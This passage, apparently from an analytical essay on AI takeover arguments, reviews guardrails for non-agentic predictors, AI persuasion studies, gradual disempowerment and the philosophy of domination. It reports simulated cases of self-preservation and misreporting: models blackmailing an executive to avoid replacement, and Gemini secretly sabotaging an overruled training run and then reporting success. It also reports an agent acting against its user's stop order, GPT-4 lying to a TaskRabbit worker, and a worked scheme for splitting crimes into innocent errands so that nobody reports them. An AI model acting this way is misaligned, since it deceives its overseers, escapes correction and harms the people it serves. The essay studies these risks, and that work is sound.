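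The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that some finite C exists. The theorem's practical value depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small C is that nothing in the training points toward dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the proportion making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

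That number is so tiny almost entirely because of the independence assumption, which is doubtful. One flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes. For instance, a Predictor that didn't understand emotional dependence might approve every harmful reply for the same reason. If one Predictor in a million had such a flaw, R would be at least one in a million, which is vastly larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their figure is only illustrative. They also argue that a hidden goal would usually either show up in the system's explanations or make its predictions measurably worse. That is plausible, but they have not shown it for any particular harm. They accept that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't prove on their own that it is small.

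The safety case also requires that the guardrail work well when a perfect Predictor gives it the best probabilities the data allow. If the dataset contains too little about a new kind of hazard, an honest Predictor may underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from the theorem, along with deliberate misuse, attacks through misleading inputs, and groups of Predictors that interact. They also specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't supply a finished method for doing it. The paper makes a serious argument that a system can predict without trying to influence anything, but it doesn't establish that any particular product is safe.

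### Decisions left to the surrounding software

A Predictor that ignores consequences can't choose between the two bank forecasts. Both satisfy the condition that Bengio and colleagues set for a published prediction *q*:

q = Q(run | publish q)

where Q is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a run if the regulator publishes *q*. Both 0.10 and 0.98 pass this test. Some questions have no answer that passes. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the true chance to 20%, and crowd onto it otherwise, which raises the chance to 80%. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points or so, and the best the system can do is publish one that is as close as possible.

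The scaffolding around the Predictor makes these choices. Bengio and colleagues allow it to take consequences into account, as long as it follows explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to choose the consistent forecast that makes harm less likely, which in this case means publishing "run unlikely".

The guardrail similarly compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it gives no answer. Suppose the chance of a run without any forecast is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Publishing the 98% forecast would raise the odds to 49 to 1, a factor of 441, so any reasonable guardrail would withhold it. The 10% forecast leaves the odds unchanged and can be released.

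Comparing every answer with silence assumes that silence is safe. If the regulator normally publishes a forecast every Monday but skips a week, depositors may guess why. Bengio and colleagues recognise that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis. They also warn that many releases that are each acceptable might together create an unacceptable risk. If each of 50 answers multiplied the odds of some harm by 1.1, and the effects compounded, the odds would be about 117 times as high.

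Their design therefore moves the choice of outcomes to where people can inspect it. A rule such as "prefer the forecast with less risk of a bank run" is much easier to read than the weights of a neural network. But someone has to write the rule, decide what counts as harm and set the limits, and a bad rule could make an honest Predictor part of a harmful system.

### The economic pull toward agents

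The most practical objection to question-answering systems is that people will turn them into systems that act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a tool AI has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a competitor who lets the machine act directly will be faster and cheaper. He added that agents are likely to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think should learn more than one limited to what its users provide.

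Genewein and colleagues accept that very capable AI doesn't have to be an agent. But they point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which puts pressure on companies to reduce it, and they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents. The growing use of agents by large companies supports that prediction so far.

Bengio and colleagues have answers to both of Branwen's points. On usefulness, they propose in the 2026 paper to put whatever agency a task requires into the scaffolding or into human procedures. The scaffolding can search databases and run programs while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effect on the world. On intelligence, they argue in the 2025 proposal that researchers can use probabilistic predictions to design good experiments,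 so scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

These replies show that a non-agentic Predictor needn't be cut off from information, which is a good answer to the claim that it would be hopelessly ignorant. They are weaker on competition, because nobody has yet shown that such a system can match agents trained directly on results, and a less careful company could save time by skipping the guardrail's checks. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their design would remove these competitive pressures. They present the guardrail partly as a precaution in case society builds powerful agents anyway, and they hope to persuade developers and governments to prefer the safer path.

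Turning a question-answering system into an agent may also take very little work. A programmer only has to add scaffolding that queries the system for the command most likely to achieve a goal and then runs that command. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a system may be an agent even when the Predictor inside it is not, and leaves the safety of such agents to later work. The owner could add such scaffolding years after the developers finished testing the Predictor, without changing its weights. A critic who calls question-answering systems harmless is therefore assuming that their owners will continue to use them only to answer questions.

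## Acting through people

An AI system that cannot act physically could still get physical work done if people obeyed it as they obey a crime boss or a dictator. The evidence on whether they would is uneven. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, but they have studied AI blackmail almost entirely in simulations, and much of what we know about devotion to chatbots comes from news reports and lawsuits.

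A helper's reliability depends on why they are helping. Someone who agrees with the system's aim may carry on without supervision. Someone the system has deceived will probably stop when they learn the truth, and a blackmail victim has a good reason to go to the police. A hired worker doesn't have to agree with the aim, but may ask what the job is for.

### Changing people's opinions

The largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which the model tried to change their mind. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved the average rating by almost 12 points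 relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, enough to take someone from 40, mild disagreement, to 52. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, a method many people fear, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

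Unlike that study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants and used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before a second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

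| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

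Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A system that needed someone's support for a year would probably have to keep talking to them. That may not be hard for a chatbot that its users open every day, but a stranger's chatbot would have to hold people's attention without paying them, as these experiments did.

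### Getting people to act

An AI system that needs people to do physical tasks for it gains little by changing only their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Those who agreed had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

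The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and supporters are easier to get to act than opponents. A system that aimed to disempower everyone would have few supporters unless it disguised its aim.

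Because opinions predict behaviour so poorly, the debaters' defeat doesn't show that an AI would also beat people at getting others to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly in the fourth experiment of the comparison with human experts, recruiting 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a text conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Another study of charitable appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), also found that language models outperformed people, and distinguishes giving from the "cheap talk" of expressing an attitude.

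Still, participants in these experiments gave only a few pence or an email address. Signing a petition after a seven-minute chat doesn't show that someone would take a day off work, let alone break into a building.

### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view that AI is a separate species. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

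Trained humans have done worse than AI so far, at least in text, though they might do better face to face, where canvassers usually work. The claim about self-interest is mostly untested. Giving away a bonus is strictly against the giver's financial interest, but people give to charity voluntarily and often feel good about it. No ethics committee would approve a proper test, which might have an AI and a professional fraudster each try to talk people out of their savings.

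Even if the prediction is right and AI never becomes more persuasive than a good con artist, it could still do far more damage by talking to more people. Con artists already persuade people to hand over their savings, but each can talk to only a few victims at a time. An AI system with the same success rate could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The prediction also covers only some of the ways the system could get help. A courier who delivers a parcel for the usual fee is acting in his own interest, whatever is in the parcel. The prediction matters more once people discover that they are helping with a takeover. A takeover would be against almost everyone's interest, so the system would then have to persuade them to continue.

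### Helpers who don't know what they are doing

In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, the person who mixes the products doesn't know what they are. The system has to deceive this person about the products, but it doesn't have to change their opinions about AI.

Researchers have seen AI agents deceive people in this way in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a research agent at an AI company. In the scenario, Gemini had objected to a training experiment that would remove a model's ability to describe its own internal states, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini put a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data, so that the experiment would change nothing. It then reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the swap only when the project leader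 asked whether the summary had left out any changes. If she had not asked, the fictional team would have released a model they wrongly believed had gone through the approved training.

The team members would have brought about the outcome Gemini was working toward by doing their jobs as usual. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model interfered secretly once in 20 runs, and the other ten never did in a total of 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often it would happen in a real laboratory. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

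The scenarios also included cases where an agent influenced people by telling the truth. In one, GPT-5.5 was working on a company founder's laptop and found evidence that he was misleading his investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the figures. Many people would approve of the warning, but it shows that an agent can turn others against its own user with accurate information that they would be right to believe.

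*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the related argument that users have good reason to trust a system that gives excellent advice nearly all the time, and so may not notice the one piece that is wrong. It's therefore a mistake, on this view, to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could then be true without being very reassuring, since the users would think they were acting in their own interest. But users can learn from a bad outcome and warn others, so this kind of influence is best suited to harm that appears late or that nobody can trace to the advice.

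### Hiring strangers

AI agents have already got people to do small jobs. In 2023, evaluators testing GPT-4 before its release had it ask a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer. GPT-4 had help from an evaluator, who gave it hints and relayed the messages. In June 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village organised an event in a San Francisco park around a story they had written, and about two dozen people came.

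To hire people, an AI system would need money, which it might steal but could also earn. Lynch and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a profitable shop inside an office.

The jobs in these examples were cheap and harmless, so the people had no reason to refuse. If a system asks strangers to do something criminal, each of them may report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stranger in 10,000 would agree and one in 1,000 would go to the police, while the rest would ignore the message. If the system keeps asking until one of the two things happens, the probability that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is:

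c / (c + r) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.09

where c is the chance that a given stranger agrees and r is the chance that they report it. Sending more messages doesn't improve these odds, because every additional message is also another chance of a report.

The system's odds are much better if it can divide the crime into errands that look innocent. If one stranger in ten would do each errand and one in 1,000 would be suspicious enough to report it, the system finds a helper before anyone reports it 99% of the time. It could fill 20 such errands without a report about 82% of the time. Criminals divide up work for the same reason. But some jobs require somebody to put the pieces together, and that person is likely to see what they make. The calculation also assumes that a single report is enough to stop the system, which depends on whether the police take the report seriously and can trace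 the messages.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

Blackmail is a way to get help from unwilling people. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether AI agents would attempt it without being told to. Sixteen models from several developers played the role of Alex, an agent that reads and sends email at a fictional firm. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The model could learn from company emails that the firm was dropping this aim, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that day, and that Kyle was having an affair.

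Many models resorted to blackmail anyway. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a blackmail message 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in none with the original wording. The rates depended on the pressure the scenario put on the model. When the replacement had the same goals as Alex, Claude Opus 4's rate was still 86%, but GPT-4.1's fell to zero. With neither a threat of replacement nor a clash of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

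The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time, making blackmail look like the only option. They also repeatedly revised the wording to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told a journalist that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

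To check whether the models had recognised the artificial set-up and were playing a part, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This result counts against the idea that the blackmail was only a performance for the testers, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

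A more important limitation for the takeover argument is that Kyle was fictional, so the simulations measured whether a model would send the message, but not whether a person would give in to it. A real executive might confess to his wife or ask a colleague to shut the agent down at once. He would also learn from the threatening message that the agent was dangerous, which he may not have suspected before.

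In one real case, according to Lynch and colleagues, an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a hostile article about him to pressure him into changing his mind. He refused and wrote publicly about the incident. An agent with a damaging secret to reveal might have had more success, as human blackmailers sometimes do.

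### What later training changed

Newer Claude models do much better in the blackmail test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main cause of the problem was a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model worked as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI systems that turn against people.

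The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

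A model that does well on the test may still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone there. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures and also found agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. Developers seem to have made blackmail much rarer in the cases they test, but they haven't ruled out other ways of pressuring people.

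### Devotion to a chatbot

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users demanded it back. The company retired the model again in February 2026, despite further protests. The users had kept it in service for several more months, mainly because they liked talking to it. Narayanan regards such attachment as a commercial matter. The publisher O'Reilly reports that he called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost", meaning another reason for customers not to change products.

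The users lost little by campaigning, and OpenAI prevailed in the end. A lawsuit against Google contains much more serious claims. In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued the company for wrongful death and product liability over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida, as Fortune (2026) reported. The account below is the family's allegation, and Google disputes its portrayal of the chatbot.

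Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to the complaint, which Wong described in the *Los Angeles Times*, the chatbot began to talk to him as though they were a couple, convinced him that he had to free it from "digital captivity", and sent him on missions to seize a synthetic body for it. In late September he went to a storage centre near Miami's airport, armed with knives, according to the *Miami Herald*. The truck he was expecting never arrived, and he left. He died by suicide a few days later, and the complaint blames the chatbot for his death. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

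It would be hard to establish how much the chatbot caused, even with a full record of the conversations, because Gavalas was also going through a divorce, facing a criminal charge and behind on his mortgage. The reported allegations could be true even if Gemini had no stable goal of its own. It may have kept adding to a fiction that he believed.

If the family's account is accurate, though, a chatbot with no physical means of acting sent an armed man to a place it had named. That is strong evidence that words on a screen can lead to physical danger, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot could build a following. The mission failed because it depended on a truck that apparently didn't exist, and the alleged influence ended with the user's death. A system trying to take control would need helpers who were dependable and able to work with others, and someone in a severe personal crisis is unlikely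 to be either.

### Turning instructions into physical results

Even a willing helper may not be able to do the job. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research.

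Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the hardest tasks. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

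The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Participants with AI got further on nearly every intermediate step, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues combined the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

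Both groups also had access to written instructions online, so the trial measured how much AI models added to other sources, not whether people can follow instructions from a screen. More than half the novices in each group grew cells without a teacher, which shows that people can turn text and videos into physical results when the task is simple enough. Few of them managed the harder tasks.

The models in the trial were well behind those available in late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Better models might also teach novices more effectively, for example by watching them through a camera and correcting their movements, though we can't tell from the trial how much more effectively.

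The result also does not apply to skilled helpers. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence, ask a more precise question and supply the manual skill that the novices lacked. A system with money could hire a commercial laboratory, as in Yudkowsky's example. However, a biologist is also more likely than a novice to recognise and refuse a dangerous request. The system could avoid this by giving each laboratory only part of the work, but then it would need someone to combine the parts. Participants in the trial did not have to combine parts and were given the equipment and materials, yet only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks.

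## Harm without any hostile act by the machine

A laboratory that mixes chemicals for an AI system serves the system's aim, whether or not its staff know it. In other arguments about AI, the machine has no harmful aim of its own. A person may supply one, an essential service may fail, or people may lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Some philosophers object even to a benevolent machine that never interferes with us. In some of these cases the danger comes mainly from people, and in others the machine can act but doesn't, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that harm doesn't require action.

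### When people do the planning

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that can plan and that understand what power would let them do, but a person could do the planning and understanding for a machine. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible works out that it could make more by using the whole world, including people, as raw material. In a modified version, the system is superb at production but can't plan strategically and doesn't understand its own situation. A man who wants power breaks his scheme into steps that the system can carry out, makes the decisions that call for judgement, hides the operation from the authorities and adds more copies of the system as the scheme succeeds. He keeps control of the future and everyone else loses it, as they do in Bostrom's version.

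In a more realistic case, an intelligence agency might have a system that is extremely good at hacking and persuasion, while the agency's officers decide whom to attack and when to stay hidden. Stuxnet was similar, in that people planned the attack and the worm carried it out. This danger could arise sooner than the one Carlsmith describes, because the system needs only the first of his three properties, advanced capability.

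One objection is that the man and the machine together form a single agent with all three properties, so the modified story moves the planning to a different part of that agent and leaves the rest of Carlsmith's argument unchanged. People who take human direction seriously reply that the move makes a practical difference. Police, courts and access controls already exist to deal with dangerous people, whereas nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a machine has safe goals. The man also has to send instructions and move money, which investigators might notice. His time also limits how many copies of the system he can direct. If each copy needs a strategic decision every hour, and each decision takes him ten minutes, he can direct only six.

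The last of these differences may disappear, because someone who can direct only six copies has a strong reason to let them make more of their own decisions. The attacker who chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina had already left most of the work to an agent. As people hand over more decisions, the case comes closer to the one Carlsmith had in mind.

Still, the objection overlooks that Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise is about systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, while the man's system does exactly what he wants. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse as a separate route to catastrophe because it can begin with a system that works as intended and can do severe harm even if the system has little autonomy. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also distinguishes people who use AI to seize power from an AI takeover, in which the systems seize it. If one man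 controls the future, humanity as a whole may have suffered a catastrophe, but AI systems haven't taken over.

The case counts against the effector requirement. A system that only writes plans and software for the man controls no machinery, yet it makes him far more dangerous. A critic could answer that the man is the threat and the system is only his tool, but a loaded gun is dangerous too, and taking away either the gun or the gunman prevents the shooting. The case doesn't count against the channel requirement, because the man can't use the system's work unless it reaches him.

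### When a service stops

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to calculate drug doses and has laid off the pharmacists who used to do it. One night the system stops. The nurses don't know what to give, and several patients die. The system hasn't attacked anyone, and the deaths result from what it failed to do.

Philosophers have studied similar cases involving people. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes whether a person did harm or only allowed it from whether the person moved or stayed still. An actor who spoils a play by not turning up seems to do harm through inaction. A benefactor who phones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment to a starving child has acted, but she seems to have allowed the child to die rather than killed him. Philosophers disagree about both examples.

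By one test, a person does harm, rather than allowing it, if the harm would not have happened had that person never existed. If I hold someone's head under water until he drowns, I kill him, because he would have lived without me. If I fail to rescue a drowning swimmer, I only let him die, because he would have drowned anyway. By this test, the hospital's system kills the patients, because without it the hospital would have kept its pharmacists.

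But the test gives the wrong answer in a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king clearly only lets him die. The hospital's system is in a similar position. Without it, the hospital would still have had its pharmacists, but the managers were the ones who dismissed them.

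Many philosophers think the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because doing harm is harder to justify. Samuel Scheffler connects it with our practice of treating one another as responsible agents, and we don't treat dosing software that way. Whether the system kills the patients or lets them die makes no difference to an engineer who wants to keep them alive. Woollard and colleagues point out that most current theories of causation count omissions as causes, so failing to water houseplants can cause their death.

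The claim that harm requires action is therefore false if "action" excludes omissions. The effector requirement is also false, because the nurses gave the drugs and the system controlled nothing in the ward. But the channel requirement still holds. The patients were at risk because the system's output normally reached the nurses, whereas a sealed system could stop for a year without affecting anyone.

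Most of the danger in this case comes from the hospital's dependence on the system. When the hospital first installs it, a pharmacist on call can take over within minutes, so a failure is a nuisance. Five years later, the hospital depends on the system and the same failure is lethal, although the program hasn't changed. Dependence also makes failures larger when many organisations use the same system. Suppose 20 hospitals have separate systems, each of which fails one night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail on a given night is 10⁻⁶⁰. If the hospitals share one system with the same failure rate, that chance rises to one in 1,000.

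An accidental failure like this can kill many people, as a power cut or a burst dam can, but it doesn't give a machine control of anything. It therefore supports the claim that AI can be dangerous, but not the takeover argument. The case would be different if the system stopped on purpose and refused to restart until the hospital gave it access to the internet. That would be an uttered threat, like a blackmail letter, and the harm would again come from the machine's own plan.

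### Gradual disempowerment

A whole society could also become dependent on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. They attribute this partly to people deliberately steering these institutions, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly to the institutions needing people to function. They think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a large society that could do without its people.

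People mostly get what they want from the economy because they earn money and spend it. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI systems can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces its staff. People then lose the wages that gave other companies a reason to sell to them.

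Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes, can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies' profits might be in the same position. Police and soldiers also limit a government's power because they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which automated forces might obey.

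Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, because only people could spread it. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it was disastrous for people.

The obvious remedies may make matters worse. If the government replaces lost wages with regular payments, for example, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would slow its use.

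Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. For example, if people's income doubled while total income grew twentyfold, their share would fall from 100% to 10%. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

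Tom Davidson raises a strong objection to the economic step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would still have income if human wages ended, because people own the machines and companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. Even if the systems did earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, a few people would become enormously wealthy, but humanity as a whole wouldn't lose control.

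Davidson has the same doubt about states. He agrees that governments might stop serving ordinary citizens, but he can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power too. If AI systems were aligned, they would advise these people truthfully, warn them and help them reach agreements. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI systems could be good, since people often decide badly.

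In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors doubts that good advisers would be enough. Suppose several local governments are in an arms race and each has an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding commitments that force the others to give in. The co-author is unsure which would happen and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

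People may also keep formal ownership after they lose control. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how it spends them. The example shows that formal power can remain after real power is gone, but it's weaker evidence that this happens peacefully, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

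Another reason for optimism is that economic growth could make people cheap to support. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026) argues that an AI able to outbid people for land and energy could still leave them worse off in a much larger economy. It also argues that what AI gains from trading with people falls to zero as its dependence on them ends. Laws that still bound the AI after that point would protect people, so their protection would depend heavily on who could enforce those laws.

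Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the processes that worsen the problem but omit those that would slow it down. People who saw their influence shrinking would probably organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. They might do so early in the decline, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička doesn't think this guarantees a good outcome, since fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, but it makes a smooth decline into powerlessness less likely. Davidson similarly argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

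These objections are good reasons to doubt that all of humanity would lose control without anyone noticing in time. They are less reassuring for people who own little and live on their wages. If the process stops with a small group of owners and officials in charge, the result is a political catastrophe rather than an AI takeover. If it continues until no human being has real influence, AI systems control the future without ever having tried to. Bales wouldn't call that a takeover, because he uses the word only for systems that actively seize power, but the loss would be just as great. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly add that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may still be able to take the decisions back.

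Gradual disempowerment is a counterexample to the claim that people can lose control only through a hostile act. It is consistent with the channel requirement, because the systems in the story run companies, advise ministers and write most of what people read. Critics who rely on the self-sufficiency requirement think people are safe as long as machines need them. Kulveit and colleagues agree that being needed protects people, but they fear that companies and governments will voluntarily end this protection, because each gains by replacing its own workers.

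### Power that is never used

In the last kind of case, people may keep their jobs, money and votes. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that we can lose our freedom even if nobody interferes with us. His theory is a form of republicanism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates freedom with not being under anyone's power, even a benevolent despot's. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it has no control over it. For Pettit, a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose isn't free, because it can go where it likes only until the rider changes his mind.

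The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this account to superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Many researchers hope to make such a system friendly. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners still have owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his reasoning in steps, which in a slightly simplified form are:

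1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere in our choices and we could not stop it.
4. Therefore, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

On Sparrow's view, citizens are free only if they can remove a government that stops listening to them. People couldn't remove a superintelligence, so by this standard they wouldn't be free even if it asked for their views and followed them, because they would be relying on its continued goodwill.

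Luck replies that the same reasoning would give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere with our choices at any time, and we could do nothing about it. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first, at least if it means we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity deciding to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI that could overrule this decision would be better than one that couldn't. Parents also have power over their children that the children can't control, and most of us don't want to abolish it.

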